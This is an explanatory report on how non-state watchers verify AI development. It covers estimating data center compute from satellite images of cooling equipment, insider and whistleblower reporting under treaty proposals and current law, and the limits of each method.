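# Societal verification and open-source intelligence on AI development

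## What non-state watching of AI development is

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization, estimates the computing capacity of closed sites from pictures of their cooling equipment. Its page *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, lists a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with a capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images, company disclosures and data about Huawei's chips.

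Non-state watchers are the researchers, journalists, campaign groups, companies and residents who watch AI development from outside government. Most of what they produce is open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning findings drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or paid, such as county building permits and commercial satellite images. The term is unrelated to open-source software or to open-weight models, which are AI systems that developers publish for download. This report uses "open watching" to mean the use of OSINT by non-state watchers.

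In societal verification, citizens, insiders and independent groups, rather than governments or official inspectors, check whether states or companies are keeping their commitments. It partly overlaps with open-source intelligence (OSINT). An engineer who reports that her employer broke a promise is taking part in societal verification, but her report is not OSINT because no outsider could lawfully have obtained what she knows. Reading trade journals is OSINT when an intelligence agency does it, but it is not societal verification.

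The phrase "societal verification" comes from nuclear arms control. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and disarmament campaigner, used it in 1992 for a way of monitoring treaties "based on the involvement of the whole community, or broad groups of it". *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from a group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, narrowed the idea to how states and international organizations use information from individuals and expert communities. Under that definition, governments still decide whether a treaty partner has complied. Rotblat's broader sense is more useful for AI because companies make many of the commitments, and a citizens' group can check them whether or not any government acts on the result.

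### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states agree to report every data center above a certain size. A researcher spots a large new building in one of the states, counts the cooling units on its roof and looks for permits. This collection of facts is monitoring. Verification is judging from those facts whether the building exceeds the agreed size, whether the agreement covers it, and whether the owner's failure to report it is a breach. Enforcement is acting on that judgement, with anything from a diplomatic complaint to sanctions.

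NTI treats monitoring as technical work and verification as a political act. Monitoring data rarely settle a case outright. A breach may be an accident, a misreading of a clause, a small test of the other side's vigilance, or a deliberate bid for military advantage, and a researcher cannot determine which by counting cooling units.

Non-state watchers can monitor AI development and publish their verdicts, but they mostly can't enforce anything except through the pressure of publicity. This limits how far they can deter cheating, since in NTI's account states may cheat when detection is unlikely or when it carries no consequence. Writers on AI agreements sometimes set aside the question of consequences. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware but covers only detection and leaves open how to respond to violations.

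### Why large data centers are hard to hide

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems need. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Developers produce a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, passing data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers. Similar chips later run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both training and inference happen in data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one building, or several near each other (usually within 10 kilometers), with a shared hardware owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI.

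Satellites can photograph part of an AI data center's cooling system, because the equipment that releases heat into the atmosphere has to stand outdoors. Chips that work on the same task exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together, which concentrates the heat. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall with a footprint of about half a square meter, holds 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses. Virtually all of that electricity becomes heat. Air cannot carry it away fast enough, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat to water, and release it outdoors through fan-topped chillers or through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates.

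The power supply is about as conspicuous. A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It needs a substation, usually rows of diesel generators for outages, and sometimes its own gas turbines. Construction brings in thousands of people from many firms. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Because projects of this size are hard to hide, Epoch AI finds the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret US program that built the atomic bomb, somewhat inapt.

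Small sites are harder to detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outside traces fade at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site a tenth of that size has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit with their cooling inside a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and they acknowledge that it rests on a single open study. If the owner does try to hide it, they do not rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one that large would be difficult.

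A data center's size can be measured by its power capacity or its computing capacity. IT power is the electrical capacity serving the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power, giving a peak PUE of 1.3. An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing capacity equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on numbers stored as eight binary digits.

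The same amount of electrical power can support different amounts of computing, because chips differ in efficiency. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, 1,037 megawatts against 946. Yet Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's computing capacity higher, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000.

### What an agreement would need checked

Governments that wanted to slow AI development could adopt a compute cap, which limits the amount of AI computing a party may own or use, or pause development by banning training runs above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, combines controls on chips with limits on training. States would ban training runs that use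 more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a year to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold for a banned run.

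Parties to such a treaty would need to know how many chips exist, where they are, and whether anyone runs an undeclared data center, meaning one whose existence or AI use its owner has not reported where an agreement requires it. They would also need to know what the chips are doing at both declared and undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner can report a building truthfully and still run unreported work inside it.

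Outsiders can count chips only indirectly. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study that argues for using such images, acknowledges that they cannot show hardware indoors. But chips leave traces in sales records and company accounts, and a building's cooling and power supply limit how many it can run. The search would get easier over time if, under a treaty, states tracked every new chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that inspectors would then need to look only for chips that already existed when the treaty began.

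A large data center gives off the same heat and needs the same substation whether or not it is declared. But a site's absence from public lists proves little. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the organization's coverage at 45 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide in early November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Much of the rest may just not have been cataloged yet.

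How the chips are used is the hardest thing to observe from outside. Watchers can estimate, with some error, a site's capacity (what it could compute with everything running at full rate), because capacity depends on equipment they can see or trace. They can learn much less about its activity, meaning what it actually computes and for whom. Thermal pictures from drones help Epoch AI establish when a site has started operating, but they don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Often Epoch AI cannot even establish which company is renting the chips.

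The 81,000 H100-equivalents at the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two hours at theoretical peak, or in a little over five hours at a third of peak. A forbidden training run that short could go unnoticed among months of permitted work. Open watching therefore suits a cap on the chips a state may own much better than a ban on large training runs, because checking the ban requires knowing what happens inside the building.

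### Inspection, espionage and open watching

A state that doubts another's word can ask for inspections, spy, or rely on what outsiders publish. Inspection gives by far the best view of activity. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. But the inspected state has to consent, and inspection puts valuable secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralize power.

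Recent diplomacy gives little sign that such consent is near. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should remain involved in major military decisions, but that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Days before that meeting, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which US and Chinese officials had discussed in September, was not yet operational. The lack of a way to verify compliance may itself make agreement harder. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

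Espionage doesn't need the consent of the state being watched. It includes human spying, hacking and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used to check another state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also counts whistleblowers and customs data as national technical means. Baker and colleagues say one advantage of espionage is that a state may be able to act alone, but they describe intelligence work as more adversarial than the alternatives and of unclear effectiveness. Third parties also have a hard time checking its findings.

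Open-source intelligence (OSINT) also needs no consent, and anyone with the skill can re-examine a published satellite image, but its reach is limited. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to six main layers of verification, which include national intelligence and whistleblower programs. By their ranking, insiders would contribute more to societal verification than OSINT does.

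The central question is whether open watching reduces the need for spying or adds privacy and security risks of its own. It might give governments evidence they would otherwise have to steal. More modestly, it might help with cueing, which means using one source to decide where a more exact source, such as an inspector, should look. Outsiders have trouble telling whether they contribute even that much, because agencies keep their own estimates secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government already has a credible secret estimate of China's AI computing, and offers a public count in case it does not.

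Watchers are also less independent of governments than they may seem. Through shutter control, a government can stop or delay the collection or sale of commercial satellite images, cutting off every group that buys them. Officials may also supply material to watchers. Releasing state intelligence through a seemingly independent group to hide its origin is called intelligence laundering.

Accurate and honest work can do harm too. In 2014, NTI listed privacy and personal data among the unsettled problems of societal verification, and anyone who tracks the careers of AI researchers handles personal data. For buildings, the concern is the mosaic effect, in which public facts that are harmless separately become sensitive when combined. For example, an attacker could combine a permit, a map of power lines and a dated photograph to work out which substation powers a particular data center.

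## Citizen and insider reporting

People who work in a data center can know things that satellite images don't show, such as what the chips are computing and for whom. Arms control writers saw the same advantage in the 1950s, when governments had few ways to look inside one another's weapons programs. Bansak (2012) describes their idea as "non-physical inspection". Inspectors would search for people's knowledge of a violation instead of the weapons themselves.

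### From "inspection by the people" to the Rotblat clause

The physicist Leo Szilard argued in 1946 that citizens should help monitor nuclear agreements. Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, developed the idea separately in the late 1950s, and Melman called it "inspection by the people". He reasoned that a government could not evade a disarmament treaty on a large scale without the help of many people, and that a leak from any one of them would spoil the plan.

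The early proposals differed mainly in how they would get people to report violations. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a rule requiring anyone who knew of a violation to report it at once to a United Nations inspection service. The UN would offer rewards and asylum, and no state could punish an informant. Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant a tax-free award of one million dollars, returnable if the information proved wrong. Bohn wanted every party to make it a crime to conceal a violation, and a government that failed to publicize that law would be in serious breach of the treaty.

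Interest faded in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave governments another way to check on each other. Portnoy (1971) reexamined the idea in *Arms Control Procedure* during the US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, and doubted that rewards or legal duties would work. A hostile government could stop an informant from collecting a reward or leaving the country. A person whose government demanded both secrecy and disclosure would probably do nothing.

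The idea returned after the Cold War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden nuclear work from them for years. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that catching 90 to 95 percent of violations was good enough for other weapons but not for a ban on nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few could blackmail everyone else. He expected inspection technology to fall short of near-certainty, so he wanted citizens to help detect violations. The treaty would require each party to pass a law giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Scientists' organizations would also monitor their own fields.

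Twenty years later Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, revived the term in a lecture named after Rotblat. In *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Gottemoeller (2012) proposed "public verification challenges", in which a government would recruit its own citizens and their phones to help prove that it had no hidden missiles. Her evidence came from a 2009 contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, which moored ten red balloons around the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found them all in under nine hours by paying people for sightings and for recruiting others. The contest showed how fast a crowd can find things in plain view, but it is weak evidence about secret programs because the balloons weren't hidden and people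 didn't risk prison for reporting them.

The working group whose report NTI published in 2014 dropped insider reporting from its version of societal verification, which would not depend on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". Three Princeton researchers, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), later tried to revive Rotblat's version during the negotiations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* called for a "Rotblat clause" that would require states both to oblige citizens to report prohibited activity and to protect those who did. The negotiators did not agree to the clause, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop.

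### Rotblat's argument, premise by premise

Rotblat's scheme works only if many people know about a violation, at least one of them is willing to report it and can do so safely, and the recipient can tell a true report from a false one. Portnoy had listed nearly the same conditions. The best-known test is the case of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons program in 1986.

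**Many people must know.** Rotblat thought this premise especially safe for nuclear weapons, which require complex facilities and many specialists. Portnoy had argued in 1971 that whether it holds depends on what the treaty limits. If a treaty froze the superpowers' missiles at well over a thousand each, neither side could add enough to matter without thousands of its citizens finding out. If it banned nuclear weapons completely, a few scientists and politicians could cheat by assembling three or four warheads small enough to fit in suitcases. People can also work on a violation without recognizing it. The German V-2 rocket had more than 80,000 parts, and someone who machined one might not have known what it was for. Portnoy proposed that the international authority advertise in technical journals which processes and specifications should arouse suspicion.

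**Someone must be willing to report.** Rotblat relied on a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of the respondents in every country said they would report secret nuclear weapons work. Among scientists and engineers, 84 percent said they would, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes. Israel's reactor at Dimona had been running for about two decades before Vanunu spoke, and his colleagues had stayed silent. Vanunu's motive was close to the one Rotblat hoped for. He said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge the program and open it to inspection.

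Rotblat hoped that people would come to feel a "loyalty to mankind" above loyalty to their country. That may be hardest where people distrust the treaty itself. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a roundtable on developing countries, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim pointed out that many people in those countries regard arms control as a tool of Western domination. Portnoy, who had a similar worry, had already concluded that the best way to make people willing to report is to convince them that the agreement serves their own country.

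**Reporting must be safe.** Vanunu spent 18 years in prison. Rotblat, one of his defenders, wanted to remove that danger by making disclosure lawful. A treaty could require this, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its members to pass criminal laws that bind their own citizens. But the accused government would still run the courts and the police. NTI notes that US espionage law allows up to ten years in prison for passing on defense information, and that Russia's 2012 treason law covers help given to an international organization. NTI also concluded that no workable scheme could protect people who disclose classified information. That exception would remove most of the protection Rotblat wanted, because a government hiding a violation can classify it.

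Portnoy suggested sending reports by ordinary post. The authority could mail itself test letters from all over a country, and missing letters would be evidence of a violation. This would show whether the government was blocking mail, but not whether it was reading it. The internet makes reporting faster but no safer. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* warns that messages on social networks are not anonymous and that they pass through gateways controlled by states.

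**The recipient must be able to judge whether a report is credible.** A government planning to cheat could flood the authority with hoaxes until nobody took the authority's warnings seriously. Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports, investigating each informant and punishing deliberate lies. These measures make hoaxes harder, but they also require a frightened engineer to give her name before the authority will consider her report.

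Portnoy took his model from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and dismissed about 95 percent without asking the accused government to comment. For arms control, he proposed sending each citizen's report first to a rival state, so the system would have depended on that state's satellite images and espionage to check the report. Only reports that passed this check would go to the accused government for an explanation and, if necessary, an inspection.

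Vanunu had photographs to support his account, and the *Sunday Times* had a nuclear physicist question him before it published his story. Israel faced very few consequences. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had given no inspector the right to act. It still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that societal verification exposes some countries' violations more than others'. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, argues that current practice has departed from the original idea and let states co-opt it to serve US and Western interests. The Princeton workshop report describes how this can happen without anyone giving orders. Analysts, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, start with countries their governments already distrust. They buy images and publish suspicions,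 which lead to calls for an investigation and then to more images of the same countries.

The criticism applies most directly to people who study foreign sites from afar. Rotblat asked citizens to report on their own governments, which in theory corrects the bias. In practice, his scheme could create the opposite bias, since people in open societies can report more safely and a treaty that relied on citizen reports would expose democracies more often. Rotblat replied that a dictatorship would have to either accept monitoring offices on its soil or refuse to sign, and that refusal would bring sanctions and import controls. That threat was credible against a country like Iraq in 1992 but is much less so against China or the United States, whose participation any AI agreement would need.

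### How likely is a report?

Melman's claim that one leak is enough can be put into numbers. Suppose *n* people know about a violation and each has the same independent probability *p* of reporting it. The chance that a particular person stays silent is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

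If each of 500 insiders independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 92 percent. If each has a 0.05 percent chance, it falls to 22 percent. Nobody can measure the individual chance of reporting in advance, and the 1958 poll doesn't help estimate it. If 69 percent of insiders really would report, a secret shared by five people would leak more than 99 percent of the time, and governments plainly keep secrets shared by more people than that.

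Small changes in the other assumptions matter about as much. The table keeps the project at 500 people throughout.

| Assumption | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 understand the violation, and one report is enough | 92% | 22% |
| All 500 understand it, but the recipient acts only on two reports | 71% | 2.6% |
| Only 50 of the 500 understand it, and one report is enough | 22% | 2.5% |
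| Ten teams of 50, with each team deciding as if it were one person | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The last row is a simple case of correlated silence. Colleagues hear the same legal briefing, sign the same contracts and see what happens to the first person who complains, so their decisions are not independent. Correlation can also extend across a whole project. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that management has persuaded everyone that the work is lawful, so nobody reports. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, it has failed, and each person reports with a probability of 5 percent. The average *p* is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 92 to 10 percent. Hiring more people barely changes that figure, because if management has persuaded everyone, the extra staff stay silent too.

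False reports can outnumber true ones even when most breaches are reported. Imagine 1,000 monitored sites, of which ten are in breach. If each breach has a 92 percent chance of producing a report, the authority can expect about nine true reports. If one in ten of the 990 honest sites also attracts a mistaken or malicious report, the authority will receive 99 false ones, and only about 8 or 9 percent of all reports will be genuine. A screening process that removed 95 percent of the false reports and kept all the true ones would raise that to around 65 percent. One way to screen is to require a second witness, but where *p* is low this would also discard most of the true reports, as the second row of the table shows.

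Insider reporting can still be useful because a government planning to cheat cannot measure *p* either, and a 22 percent chance of exposure may be enough to deter it. Portnoy thought this deterrence, along with the doubts a public campaign would raise among officials, might matter more than the violations caught.

### Who would know of a breach at an AI company

Portnoy's contrast between missiles and suitcases applies quite directly to AI. A cap on the number of chips a state may own resembles the freeze on missiles. Exceeding the cap by a meaningful amount takes purchasing staff, network engineers, technicians to install the racks, and thousands of construction workers. Most of these people would know they were building an AI data center, but few would know whether its owner had declared it, because only a handful of lawyers and managers see the filing. If a treaty authority published its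 list of declared sites, any worker could check whether the site was on it, and many more people could recognize a violation.

A ban on large training runs is closer to the suitcase case, since a big site could finish a forbidden run within hours. Only the people who wrote the training code and those who assigned chips to it would be certain to know. Technicians in the same building would see busy machines but could not tell the run from permitted work. If a dozen people understood the run and each had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would be about 6 percent. A report is more likely in a long research program, where a developer makes many forbidden runs and the staff discuss the results, because more people learn of the program and they have longer to decide whether to report it.

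### Legal protections and reporting channels

California has the most specific law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, a small step toward Rotblat's idea of citizen's reporting.

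The definition of a covered employee is the weak point, because it includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably exclude outside contractors, as well as a purchasing clerk who noticed 20,000 unreported chips. The clerk could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. But that would help only if the limit on chips were part of US law as well as a treaty, which is why Rotblat insisted that every party change its own laws.

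At the federal level, AI staff depend mostly on laws written for other purposes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act pays people whose information leads to large penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Neither law covers reports of an unsafe or undeclared training run unless the company has also misled investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. The bill would also protect contractors and former staff, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

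The European Union protects a wider group of people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers, and it requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the act itself from August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. EU law also requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a requirement similar to a treaty declaration. An employee who knew that her company had failed to do so could report a violation of existing law. However, the directive leaves national security to the member states, so it would largely not cover a secret government project.

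China's Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report conduct that endangers network security. The reports go to state authorities, who must keep the informant's identity confidential. An engineer who instead took evidence of a state-backed violation to a foreign or international body would risk prosecution for espionage or disclosing state secrets. NTI thought it unlikely that Chinese leaders would welcome any effort to mobilize their citizens for verification, although it found Chinese experts willing to help interpret public evidence.

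Under all these laws, reports go to a domestic authority or, in the EU, a regional one. None of them creates an international body to receive reports, which Clark and Sohn, Portnoy and Rotblat all regarded as essential. If a government were itself breaking an AI agreement, its employees would have to report the breach to that same government or report it abroad without protection.

### What happened when AI company staff spoke out

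The best-documented disclosure concerns OpenAI's exit contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement never to criticize it, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. In May, the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements, which also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed. Within days, the company said it would not cancel anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the ban on criticism. In June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators.

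The contracts are a real case of correlated silence, because one document kept a group of former employees quiet at the same time. Many of them could speak once the company withdrew it. The claim was also unusually easy to check, because everyone who had left had a copy of the paperwork.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case was harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, after he wrote a memo to its board saying the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the memo was a large part of the reason, but OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. The evidence that could settle the dispute is in internal records, as evidence of a forbidden training run would be. An engineer who reported such a run would need usage logs or similar documents to be believed, and copying them could get her sued for stealing trade secrets.

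## Measuring known data centers from satellite images

Once analysts know where a data center is, they can use satellite photographs to estimate how much power its computers could draw and to check whether construction is as far along as the owner claims. The photographs hold far less information than usage logs, but anyone can buy them without exposing an employee, whereas an engineer who copies logs to prove a violation risks a lawsuit.

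### What analysts can see at each resolution

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Most work on data centers uses optical images, which record reflected sunlight and look like ordinary photographs taken from above.

| Pixel size | Usual source | What analysts can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings |
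| 50 cm | Commercial satellites, with some older images free in Google Earth | Cooling towers, rows of generators, substations |
| 30 cm or finer | Commercial satellites and aircraft | The individual fans on each cooling unit |

Epoch AI dates the first land clearing and the completion of roofs using images from Sentinel-2, a European Space Agency mission that photographs the same places frequently. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters, so a cooling fan 5.5 meters wide is too small to make out. The satellites also record near-infrared light, which living plants reflect strongly. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* measures the loss of plant cover with a standard index, (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red), which falls when builders clear a field.

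At a resolution of 50 centimeters, the same fan is 11 pixels across. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) study treats 50 centimeters as the coarsest resolution at which analysts can identify a data center's equipment. Smaller fans need sharper images, since a fan one meter wide spans two pixels at 50 centimeters and a little over three at 30. Some of Epoch AI's capacity estimates depend on counting fans of this size.

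Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to FAS, and a recent, sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth is free, but users cannot choose the date of an image or learn its exact resolution. Epoch AI buys archived images and orders new ones, mostly through a reseller called SkyWatch. Its public viewer has only five high-resolution images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and three of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so its analysts have to infer what happened between images.

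Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three kinds of equipment together:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, which stand beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are narrower boxes in evenly spaced rows along the building. They have no fans, which helps analysts distinguish them from cooling units.
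- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

A building's surroundings also help identify it. FAS notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. A nearby substation can be misleading, because it may serve a neighboring factory.

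### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's method starts by identifying how a data center is cooled, because the heat the building gives off reflects the power its computers draw. A cooling tower has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

Analysts then count the units and estimate how much heat each can remove. Epoch AI derived its estimates from the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which show a strong relationship between a unit's capacity and features visible from above. These are the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers. Two formulas turn the result into electrical power:

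IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and total facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has evidence for another value.

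Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a check on the capacity estimate. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these dimensions, Epoch AI's model calculates 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document gives the nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removal:

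144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree to within 1 percent, but both are for the towers' cooling capacity, and the computers may draw much less power. If the peak PUE is 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling should correspond to between 175 and 210.5 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts each finished building at 79 megawatts. The entry does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter equipment later. If other companies do the same, counting their towers would overstate the size of their sites.

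The next step is to convert power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a factor of 1.74. If a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips are rated at 1,000 watts each, each chip accounts for 1,740 watts, and the building holds about 57,500 chips.

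Computing capacity follows from the speed of the chips:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

If each of the 57,500 chips is twice as fast as an H100, the building has 115,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data sheets normally list double the speed used here, because they include the speedup from "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves those figures because it believes most large training runs don't use sparsity.

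All of this depends on knowing which chips are inside, and people outside the company usually don't know. Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. Some of the ownership data for xAI and Amazon come from Epoch AI's own work on their data centers, so it uses only the data that don't depend on that work, to avoid circular reasoning.

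The assumption about chips has a large effect on the estimates for Omaha. Epoch AI assigns all three finished buildings the same 79 megawatts of IT power, but it estimates the computing capacity of the first at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second at 48,000 and the third, which it believes opened in June 2026, at 111,000. The third estimate is nearly three times the first because Google had more efficient chips by the time that building opened.

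Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has, and the calculation can run the other way:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI can seldom use a company's disclosed chip count, but trusts it more than a count of cooling units. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists about 50,000 Nvidia chips, 103 megawatts of IT power and 127,000 H100-equivalents for the site's first building, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. Disclosures also need interpreting. For example, Nvidia's GB200 package contains two B200 chips, so a company that announces 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

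### How accurate the estimates are

A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on operating conditions. FAS points out that analysts can count the fans in an image but cannot tell how fast they turn. FAS puts Epoch AI's range for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

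Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. It describes its estimates as "near-perfect" in the two cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, its model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But the largest errors were originally greater, and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A model usually fits the data it was tuned on better than new data, so this range probably understates the error at an unfamiliar site.

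Epoch AI expects an individual estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If it estimates 100 megawatts, there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140. If a treaty limited a site to 100 megawatts and outsiders estimated 120, the estimate would be a good reason to ask for an inspection, but it wouldn't establish a breach. Estimates in H100-equivalents are less certain still, because any mistake about the type of chip adds to the error in IT power.

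Checking a compute cap on a whole country would require adding up many such estimates. Independent errors would partly cancel, with some sites too high and others too low, but errors shared across sites would remain. If analysts assumed a newer chip than the country's companies used, they would overestimate the computing power of every site, and covering more sites would not correct the total.

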